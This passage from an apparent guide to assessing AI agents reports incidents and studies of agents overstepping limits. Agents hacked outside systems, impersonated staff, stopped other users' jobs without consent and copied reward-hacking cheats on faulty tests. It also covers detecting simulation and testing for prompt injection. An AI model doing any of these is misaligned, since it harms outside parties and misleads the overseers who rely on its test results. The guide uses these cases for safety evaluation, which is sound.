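Changing the whole benchmark can completely reorder the models. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. W was 0.10. The benchmarks measured different dangers, such as obeying harmful requests and following hidden instructions, so the disagreement doesn't come only from differences in tools. With so few benchmarks, W had to reach about 0.45 to be statistically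 significant, so the test could have missed moderate agreement. Even so, a company can't assume that the safest model on one benchmark will be the safest in its own system.

### Counting the people outside

AISI set out to measure what the models could do on a simulated network. The project's maintainers were not part of that question, and a list of everything that could affect the result might not have included them. An assessor should therefore also list the people and organisations that the system can affect, both for the test and for the finished product.

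Incidents similar to AISI's have occurred in other evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a partner had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. In October 2026, agents in another organisation's evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data.

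The researchers at Hubbard Brook measured what left their watershed as well as what entered it, and an assessor can likewise monitor an agent's outgoing traffic. AISI discovered the attack this way, but its general security monitoring flagged it only after the agent had acted. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens.

Looking back through old records is much harder. AISI has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026 because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

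What an agent leaves outside a test can also affect later runs. One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent, and the result of nine runs in 43 is a less reliable estimate of Mythos 5's tendencies than it appears.

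For the invoice agent, the second list would include suppliers, their agents, anyone else it can email, and strangers whose web forms it can fill in. The company could count the agent's messages to people who are not on its supplier list, which should be close to zero. The company needs to know who those people are before it can assess whether it would be liable to them.

### Live, copied and simulated tools

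An assessor can test an agent with the real tools, with copies of them, or with a program that simulates their replies. This choice affects both what the test can reveal and who it could harm.

| Tools used | What the test shows | What it misses | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | How the agent and the current services behave together | Dangerous actions that the assessor can't risk allowing | Anyone the tools can reach |
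| Copied, with false data | How the real software handles requests and permissions | Later changes to the live service, and the reactions of real people | Nobody, if the copy is properly isolated |
| Simulated | What the agent tries to do in many situations | Faults in the real tools, and behaviour that changes when the model notices the simulation | Nobody, if no request leaves the simulator |

Simulation lets assessors run tests that would be reckless on real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's tests of that model before its public release, with its cyber filters off and other language models simulating the entire internet. But a simulation may not be realistic enough to convince the model being tested. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, compared with 24% for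 GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays of the incident for this reason. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, since Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated.

The simulator also affects the result. If it generates a login page that always works, an agent may get further than it could on the real internet. If it generates too many obstacles, the agent may look safer than it is. Simulated tests can also raise false alarms. Li and colleagues cite an older study with simulated tools in which only 68.8% of the identified failures proved to be real-world risks.

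A company could use simulated tools to find out what its agent attempts, then repeat the worrying cases on copied tools to see whether the permissions would stop them. Live tests could come last, with small payments to accounts the company owns. At every stage, the isolation has to prevent harm even if the agent misbehaves, as AISI (2026) requires of test environments. Before each run, the assessor should try to reach an outside address from the test machine. A check like this could have exposed the mistaken connections in Anthropic's four cases before any model found them.

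### Testing permissions and combinations

Permissions are easier to test than a model's behavior because the test doesn't have to involve the model. The assessor can use the agent's credentials to send a forbidden request, such as a change of bank details without approval, and see whether the software rejects it. If the rule is fixed code, one rejection is much stronger evidence than one test in which the model didn't send the request.

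Permissions also change, often through a small update that nobody thinks of as a safety matter. Dutta and Moharir made 33 artificial changes to their agents' records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their software identified the type of change every time. It compared only declared records, so it would miss an unrecorded change. After each update, the company should compare the records and also repeat the forbidden requests.

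Combinations are harder to assess because their number grows quickly. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs and 1,023 possible sets, even ignoring the order in which it uses them. Most of these don't need a separate test. If four of the tools bring in outside content and three can change something outside the system, there are only 12 direct routes from outside content to an action. The assessor can plant a harmless, marked instruction in each source of content and see whether it triggers any of the three actions. Stored notes need a separate test because an agent may read an instruction, save it, and act on it a month later.

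A firm limit at a point every route must pass through is better still. If the payment step blocks any account that a person hasn't approved, the limit holds for all 1,023 sets, and the assessor can focus on whether anything can bypass that step.

Some faults appear only when two tools are available together, whether or not content passes between them. Six well-chosen configurations can cover all four on/off combinations for every pair among ten tools, but they may miss a fault that needs three tools. Each configuration also needs repeated runs, because an agent may behave well in one run and badly in the next. If misconduct occurred at the rate AISI found for Mythos 5, nine runs in 43, an assessor would need 13 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, one run in 35, the assessor would need 104.

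## Assessing other agents and combined effects

An agent that passes every test when run alone may still behave badly among other agents, because agents copy one another, rely on one another's work and compete for the same resources. The invoice company's agent exchanges messages with its suppliers' agents, and other customers' agents write to the same suppliers. Some harm comes from many organisations doing the same reasonable thing at once, so it can't be seen from inside any one company.

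### Influence that runs in loops

A river carries nitrogen from a farm to the bay, and none of it flows back to the farm. Between agents, influence can return to where it started. One agent reads another's work, builds on it and saves the result, which the other agent then reads. The SPARROW model multiplies a load by shares that are never larger than 1, so a load can only shrink on its way downstream. An error that passes between agents can grow. If each error leads to an average of r further errors, and r is below 1, then:

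total errors = first errors ÷ (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, one initial error leads to a total of two errors, counting the first. When r is 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or more, errors can keep spreading until there are no more agents to reach. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total, as would doubling the number of initial errors.

Loops can also run through people and markets. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of programs that predict house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and those prices feed into later predictions. Such loops don't always make things worse. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings responded to AI agents' choices. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's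 rules, not the mix of models.

A group of agents can do worse than another group whose members look the same when tested separately. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents read the same record and could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups, all nine prompts contained the same number, while in others each contained a different one. The full set of prompts was identical in both conditions, and only the grouping changed. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers but 5.12 with a common number. The agents chose option A almost equally often in the two conditions, 158 and 160 times out of 216, so counting individual choices would not have revealed the difference. The effect did not appear with Haiku, which chose A whatever the numbers were.

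### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from their teammates. Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, committing to each design and main analysis before starting. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

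The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. In most team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

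Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence that told teams their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone also got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when teams did not get it, 4 of 68 agents did. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

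Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated too. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate in the team chat worked well if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already recorded as accepted.

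Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. After three further rounds, cheating reached 30% where the honest agents said nothing and 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid planted only the first cheater and did not control which agents later had a cheating neighbour.

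The 94% and the network results come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When shown one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. But not all Claude models resist copying. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

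The cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting each task in a fresh conversation may remove much of the effect.

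### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also become less safe without any member breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders that all used the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

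The instructions required a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both requirements, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would bring the average to $1,445 even with no false alarms. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times and measured the share of cases that the program caught.

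With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than single agents, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaved on another task.

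The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident assumes that someone else will call for help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm to patients or try to fix it. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the behaviours were identified in the transcripts by another AI model that had access to each run's outcome. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

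Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a coder who served as safety lead and had authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

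The two goals conflicted by design, so a team that caught fewer sepsis cases also saved money. The study therefore shows how teams and single agents choose between safety and cost, but not that teams would miss more cases when safety costs nothing.

### One agent for each person

Agents that work for different people have no shared employer to appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups where each user had their own agent with groups where a single agent served everyone. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients seeking urgent appointments, people arranging a group order or booking, and programmers trying to merge code before a deadline.

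A single agent did better than a team in all four settings. With the shared budget, one Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another and 7% for teams that couldn't. Larger groups did worse, partly because fewer agents acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

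A good group score could also hide unfair treatment. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so an assessor who looked only at the total would have preferred them.

The remedies depended on the setting. With the shared budget, adding a team lead helped at every group size. In the group bookings, the key request often arrived too late. Someone had sent it to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of runs, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. When failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with the order blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Repeating them without the block succeeded in 46%, so less than half of that success was due to the block. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

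### From the experiments to working systems

All three studies use situations that make failure likely. Vaid's problems can't be passed honestly, the goals in Srinivasan and colleagues' study conflict, and the users in Paliskara and colleagues' study want more than is available. Such situations arise in real work, but not in every task. If one programming task in 200 had a faulty test, and every agent that met one cheated, cheating would affect 0.5% of tasks. The figure could be higher if agents then copied the cheat in other tasks.

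The groups also differ from those a company is likely to encounter. Most contained copies of one model, while a supplier's agent and a customer's agent may come from different developers. Few included people who could intervene. A single agent that serves everyone is a useful comparison, but competing companies would rarely give one agent all their private information.

However, agents have influenced one another outside experiments of this kind. Without anyone arranging it, later agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had advertised on GitHub. Beyond these three studies, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. The experiments are good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members, but weak evidence of how often this will happen in a particular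 company.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

In a combined effect, each system's contribution is acceptable but the total is not. Suppose a small supplier has one clerk who can handle 100 requests a day. Forty customers each have an agent that sends five requests a day, so the clerk receives 200 and starts approving them without reading them. Each customer could test its own agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

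Environmental planners have long dealt with harm of this kind. The US Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) gives the example of wetlands that disappear bit by bit under permits to dredge and fill, and uses the ecologist William Odum's phrase for the problem, "the tyranny of small decisions". The handbook was never binding, and US law on such reviews has changed since, but the method is still used elsewhere.

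A cumulative effects assessment starts from the resource at risk and estimates the combined effect of all the pressures on it. The table follows the steps in EPA Western Australia's *Guideline for Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2026) and applies them to an imaginary group of employers that use the same model to screen job applicants.

| Step | Environmental practice | Employers using the same model |
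|---|---|---|
| Choose the resource | Something the project affects that is also under other pressure | An applicant's chance of an interview with at least one employer |
| Set limits in space | The resource's own range, such as a catchment or migration route | Employers in one region that hire for the same kind of job |
| Set limits in time | The life of the project and any effects that outlast it | Until the employers change models, plus the time rejected applicants stay out of work |
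| Describe the present state | Current condition and trends, which already reflect past and present activities | The share of applicants whom every employer now rejects |
| Add foreseeable actions | Projects seeking formal approval, and pressures such as climate change | Employers planning to adopt the model, and updates the provider has announced |
| Compare with a threshold | A legal standard or an ecological limit | The largest acceptable share of applicants whom every employer rejects |

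The Australian authority warns against defining the area too broadly, because this makes the effect look smaller. Employers who counted every job in the country would find that almost nobody was excluded. The authority also warns against considering only what one project adds. If each new employer excluded another 0.5% of applicants, each addition would look small, however many people earlier employers had already excluded.

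One company can manage this work because foreseeable projects need only a rough estimate. The last step is the hardest to transfer to AI. Water has legal quality standards, but few laws limit how many people a group of AI systems may wrongly reject, so someone has to choose and defend a threshold.

### Many organisations relying on one model

If every employer uses the same model in the same way, an applicant it misjudges may be misjudged everywhere. Using different models should help, but only if they make different mistakes.

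*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine AI judges, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies.

| Study | Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | How often two models that are both wrong give the same answer | 60% | 33% if they chose at random |
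| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Share of items on which all nine judges are wrong | 5.1% | Under 0.1% if their errors were independent |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Average correlation between two models' forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |

The number of models in a panel can therefore give a false sense of security. If the average correlation between the errors of k models is c, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

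independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. A large panel may even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Choosing models from different makers helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models. By one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method it rose slightly. Their formula explains why. If two checkers each accept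 a share p of false claims, then:

share that both accept = p² + c × p × (1 − p)

For example, suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. Both would accept 1% of false claims if their errors were independent, but 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce the share both accept to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce it to 2.0%, so in this case improving accuracy helps more than lowering the correlation.

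Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that pairwise correlations understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions. An assessor should therefore count the cases in which every model is wrong.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what these measurements mean, since two models may both fail a question simply because it is hard. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. However, their measure of difficulty came from the models' own answers, so it could also hide real similarity. The cause of shared failures matters for choosing a remedy, because changing models won't help much if the task is hard for all of them. It matters less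 for estimating harm, because an applicant whom every employer wrongly rejects is just as badly off whether the cause was similar models or a CV that was hard to assess.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the hiring problem, with each employer interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Part of that difference is legitimate because good recruiters would also agree that some applicants were a poor match, so the 20% is not a measure of wrongful rejection.

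Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on one algorithm makes people more likely to be excluded from every opportunity. They conclude that some objections to relying on one algorithm have force but none is decisive in general. Shared judgement can be useful when it is right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With sound information, more AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. When all of them read the same false commentary, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

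The commentary was extreme, since every trader read in every round that the asset was worth 25 to 30% less than it appeared. Even so, the simulation shows why an assessor of many similar systems needs to examine their shared sources of information as well as their shared model. Adding more traders would not have corrected the error, because they would all have read the same commentary.

### Testing a group of agents

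A company can't test its agent with every other agent it might meet. It should include those that write something its agent reads, act on what its agent writes, check its agent's work or compete with it for something scarce. To find out whether one of these agents matters, the company can replace it with a simple program that sends fixed replies. If the rate of harm stays the same across a range of replies, the company can probably leave that agent out of the test.

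Assessors should vary the number of partners, because problems may appear only above a certain group size. Groups of one, four and sixteen would have revealed the falling participation that Paliskara and colleagues found. Assessors should start with no badly behaved partners and then add one, since a single accepted cheat was enough to change most of Vaid's agents.

The tester should also vary the partners' behaviour, making some mistaken, some dishonest, some slow and some silent. The tester should change when messages arrive, what the shared record marks as accepted, and whether the partners use the same model. Each result should be compared with that of a single agent that has the same instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues gave some of their single agents extra safety instructions to separate the effect of the team's structure from that of a reminder to be careful.

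When agents influence one another, the number of groups matters more than the number of agents. The formula for independent votes also applies here, so a network of 256 agents whose behaviour has an average correlation of 0.1 provides only about as much information as 10 independent agents. If 20 separate groups showed no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

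A simulated population is enough to find out how a failure could happen, compare two designs or check whether a remedy works. It can also give a reasonable estimate of harm if the company runs all the agents itself and can reproduce their real workload. It isn't enough when the partners use unknown models, or when customers, fraudsters or prices would respond to what the agents do. In those cases, the company can replay real messages from its logs and then introduce the system to a few partners at a time.

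Cost also limits what a company can simulate. Teams of Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each. A small company would do better to test the few group arrangements most likely to cause the harm it has chosen to assess.

### What one company cannot see

Even a well-funded company would not know how many of its competitors rely on the same model for the same decision. The model's provider may know who its customers are, but not what happens to the people their systems affect. Counting the job applicants whom many employers all rejected, for example, requires records from each of those employers.

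In Western Australia, the regulator can lead an assessment of a whole region, as it did for Exmouth Gulf in 2021, which may leave individual developers with less to do. It also supports shared indexes of wildlife and marine surveys, and encourages developers to exchange information where commercial confidentiality allows. An AI regulator could do something similar by collecting figures on which models organisations use for hiring, lending or payments, and by comparing outcomes across them. Shared incident reports would help with sudden failures, because ten companies that each see one odd payment may not realise they have the same problem.

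Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should be able to act early in such cases. By the time regulators fully understand a failure that spreads between systems, it may be too late to contain it. But if they act early, they will sometimes restrict a system that would have done no harm, which is a reason to begin with shared monitoring. Until that monitoring exists, a company can ask its provider how widely others use the model for the same purpose. If the provider won't answer, the company has to assume a figure.

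## Setting assumptions for what cannot be inspected

A company whose provider won't answer its questions is in much the same position as a state near the mouth of a river, which has to limit the pollution in its own water even though some of it comes from states it doesn't govern. US regulators have a method for choosing what figure to assume in this situation. Much of the method also applies to AI systems, but it relies on adding up the harm from different sources, which sometimes gives the wrong answer.

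### The equation for a shared river

For a watershed inside one state, EPA's *Frequent Questions about the Chesapeake Bay TMDL* defines the limit as the sum of the amounts allotted to point sources, the amounts allotted to nonpoint sources and a margin of safety. In EPA's *Considerations for the Development of Multijurisdictional TMDLs* (2012), a memo on watersheds that cross borders, the agency also counts what neighbouring states contribute:

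allowed load = point sources + nonpoint and background sources + adjacent and upstream loads + margin of safety

Background sources are natural. An upstream load flows in from another state, while an adjacent load comes from a state that shares the same river or lake. Both are boundary loads because they come from outside the area the planner controls. The margin of safety is the part of the allowed load that planners leave unassigned because their estimates are uncertain.

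Planners mostly want to know how much their own state may still release, which they can find by subtraction:

load left for the state's own sources = allowed load − margin of safety − boundary load

Every pound the planner adds to the assumed boundary load therefore reduces what local towns and farms may discharge by a pound. If the assumption is too low, the water stays dirty even when everyone in the state complies, and if it is too high, local people pay for unnecessary cuts.

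Planners can measure an upstream pollutant load fairly easily at the border, from the river's flow and the pollutant's concentration. Adjacent loads mix in the shared water, so planners usually need a computer model to separate them. An AI company has a similar difficulty when its own agent and a supplier's agent both write to a shared record. Unless each entry is labeled with the agent that wrote it, nobody can tell which agent's mistake caused a wrong payment.

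The memo is nonbinding advice from EPA, and the agency's web page for it, *Draft Considerations for the Development of Multijurisdictional TMDLs*, still described it as a draft in June 2026. Its age is less of a problem, because EPA's basic support for writing and reviewing these limits dates from 1991 and has changed little, according to the agency's *TMDL Support Documents*.

### Four cases at a state border

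The memo covers four cases, which depend on who sets the limit and whether the load crossing the border contributes to harm on the other side.

| Who sets the limit | Does the upstream load contribute to harm downstream? | What EPA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream state | No | Use the existing upstream load and expect no cut |
| Downstream state | Yes | Assume no more than the cut needed to meet the downstream state's standards, and allow for any doubt that it will happen |
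| Upstream state | No | Keep the load low enough that it doesn't start to cause harm downstream |
| Upstream state | Yes | Work out the cuts needed on both sides, or estimate a total for the downstream state that would meet its standards when combined with the upstream load |

An upstream load that does no harm today can still grow. EPA points out that the downstream state has no assurance that the load will stay at its present level, and advises planners to consider this when they set the margin of safety.

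When the upstream load does contribute to the harm, the downstream planner may assume some improvement because US law gives a reason to expect it. In Arkansas v. Oklahoma (1992), the Supreme Court upheld EPA's rule that an upstream state's permits can't cause a violation of a downstream state's standards. But those permits don't cover most farm runoff. If the plan doesn't document how the upstream state can make its cut, the downstream state may have to cut its own pollution further. An assessor who depends on someone else's improvement should likewise not count a reduction that lacks documented support.

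The rule can require a downstream state to make up for pollution that its upstream neighbour caused. The justification is that fish respond to the total amount of pollution, whoever released it. But the upstream state has less reason to act if the downstream state always makes up the difference. Downstream states can ask EPA to convene a conference about runoff from other states, though they have rarely done so.

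### When a promised cut counts

Regulators apply a similar rule within a single state. Keehner (2012), in *Supplemental Information for Reviewing Reasonable Assurance in TMDLs*, reminded EPA's regional offices of 1991 guidance that a state may set looser limits for its sewage works because it expects farms to cut their runoff only if there is "reasonable assurance" that the farms will do so. Otherwise, the sewage works and other point sources must make the entire cut, because they are the only sources whose limits the federal government can enforce.

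In 2002, EPA approved a plan that failed this test, Vermont's phosphorus limit for Lake Champlain. The Conservation Law Foundation sued in 2008, alleging that the limits on point sources were too weak and that the plan gave no reasonable assurance of cuts elsewhere (EPA, 2015). Lake Champlain Basin Program's *TMDL Program* reports that EPA withdrew its approval in 2011, citing weak assurance about runoff and an inadequate margin of safety. A new limit for Vermont followed in 2016.

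Keehner lists five things for reviewers to check. They apply almost as well to a vendor's promise to make fewer errors as to a farmer's promise to reduce runoff.

| What EPA's reviewers look for | What a company should find out about a vendor's promise |
|---|---|
| How planners calculated the present load and the expected cut | How the vendor measured its present error rate, and which change will lower it |
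| How the limits for point sources depend on cuts by others | Which of the company's own limits would be too loose if the vendor missed its target |
| A schedule with milestones | When the error rate should fall, and to what level |
| A way to monitor progress | Who will measure the rate, and on which cases |
| Follow-up actions | What the company will tighten if the rate doesn't fall |

A contract that only offers a refund would fail most of these checks. Even a sincere promise can fail. Keehner warns that measures against runoff may not suit the watershed, that people may design or carry them out badly, and that some polluters may not take part. Similarly, a verification service could choose a fix that works for large companies' accounts but not for small suppliers', or depend on a data supplier that refuses to change.

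When the six Chesapeake Bay states and the District of Columbia submitted draft plans in 2010, EPA concluded that two of the seven plans would meet their nitrogen and phosphorus limits if carried out, but that none gave enough assurance that they would be. It responded with "backstops", tighter limits on sources it could regulate, such as sewage works. The states then strengthened their plans, and EPA dropped most of the backstops. EPA credits cooperation and state leadership for the improvement, though the threat of tighter limits probably helped.

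### Nitrogen from the land and the air

The Chesapeake plan allows 201.6 million pounds of nitrogen a year, of which 185.9 million may come from the land and 15.7 million may fall from the air directly onto tidal water. EPA divided the land allowance among the states and the District of Columbia and assigned the airborne allowance to federal air rules.

EPA's *Establishing the Allocations for the Basin-Jurisdictions* (2014) explains the division. The measures that control fertiliser and manure also work on nitrogen that falls on a field, so EPA left that nitrogen in the states' share. Only cleaner air can reduce the nitrogen that falls on open water, because measures on land cannot catch it.

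EPA expected existing air regulations to lower this direct load from 17.9 to 15.7 million pounds by 2020, an estimate it made with a national air model. It relied on this outside improvement but counted only the cuts that existing law required, with no advance credit for voluntary efforts. A state that cut its emissions further could ask for credit later.

An earlier plan shows how leaving out sources that planners don't control can weaken a target. *Development of the Chesapeake Bay Watershed Total Maximum Daily Load Allocation* (Linker, Batiuk and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1987 goal to cut the nutrients entering the bay by at least 40%. When officials turned this goal into figures in 1992, they applied it only to "controllable" loads. They excluded nitrogen from the air, runoff from forests and everything from Delaware, New York and West Virginia, which hadn't signed the agreement.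 The actual target was therefore a cut of only 22% for nitrogen and 33% for phosphorus.

The invoice company could make the same mistake. Suppose it called the verification service and its suppliers' agents uncontrollable and promised to cut all other wrong payments by 40%. The illustrative figures in its ranking table attribute 5.5 of its 10 wrong payments a month to those other sources, so keeping the promise would prevent 2.2 wrong payments a month, or 22% of the total.

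### Deployers and providers

A deployer, meaning a company that uses another firm's model or service in its own system, is in the same position as the downstream state. If an outside service contributes little to the harm, the deployer can use the service's current error rate, measured in its own work, and assume no improvement. It should leave some margin because the provider may change the service without notice. The search service that the invoice agent uses for web lookups is an example.

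The bank verification service contributes much more. The invoice company can count on the service to improve only if the vendor has documented how it will improve. The company also has a weaker legal position than a downstream state. The vendor owes it what the contract and the general law require, which may not include keeping to a limit of 8 wrong payments. The company should therefore start from the present error rate. If it can't measure that rate, it should use the highest rate that its evidence doesn't rule out. If the vendor's promise depends on a promise from its own data supplier, the company needs evidence for both.

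A provider whose model other companies will build on is in the position of the upstream state. If its errors don't contribute to harm in its customers' systems, its task is to make sure that updates to the model don't change this. A state can see on a map where its rivers go, but the provider of a general-purpose model may not know what many of its customers do with it. It can at least publish which uses it has tested and not assume the others are harmless.

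If the provider's errors do contribute to harm, the provider has the same two options as an upstream state. It can study the customer's system in detail, which is practical for a few large customers. Otherwise, it can estimate what customers would have to do for the whole system to be safe. Suppose a model misreads one invoice in 1,000. A customer with 10,000 invoices a month would get about 10 errors. If it could accept only one wrong payment a month from these errors, its checks would have to catch at least 90% of them. The provider can publish that condition alongside the error rate, and each customer can test whether its checks meet the condition.

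Customers will also have different limits. When two states set different standards for the same water, EPA advises planners to meet the stricter one. A model provider may find it too expensive to meet the strictest customer's limit for everyone, when one customer writes advertisements and another checks medical doses. But unlike an upstream state, which can't choose where its river flows, a provider can refuse to supply its model for a use it can't support.

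### Dividing the invoice agent's limit

The invoice company has a limit of 8 wrong payments a month and now makes 10. It sets aside a margin of 1, which leaves 7 to divide among the five sources. All figures are illustrative.

The company takes the verification service's 3.0 wrong payments as its boundary load, because few of its own checks can catch the service's mistakes. The other four sources also start outside the company, but it can reduce the harm they cause by checking more carefully. Those four sources now cause 7.0 wrong payments, and that number has to fall to 4.0.

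| Source | Now | Plan that takes the service as it is | Plan that relies on the vendor's promise | The same plan if the promise fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Verification service | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Suppliers' own agents | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The model's own errors | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Web lookups | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

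In the plan that takes the service as it is, most of the cut comes from emails. The company still receives 20 forged emails a month, but better checks reduce the share that succeed from 20% to 7.5%. An equal percentage cut for all four sources would have to be 43%. That would probably mean spending a lot for very little gain on web lookups, where the checks already catch 98% of faults, though it would look fairer.

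EPA had to make a similar choice for the Chesapeake. It compared the nitrogen each area would release with no controls and with every practicable control in place, a scenario it called "everyone, everywhere, doing everything". The difference was the amount the area could control. EPA then asked for larger cuts where each pound did more harm to the bay. For sewage and other wastewater, the required cut ranged from 67 to 90% of the controllable nitrogen. The invoice company could make the same comparison for each source before dividing its 7. New York and West Virginia still rejected EPA's division.

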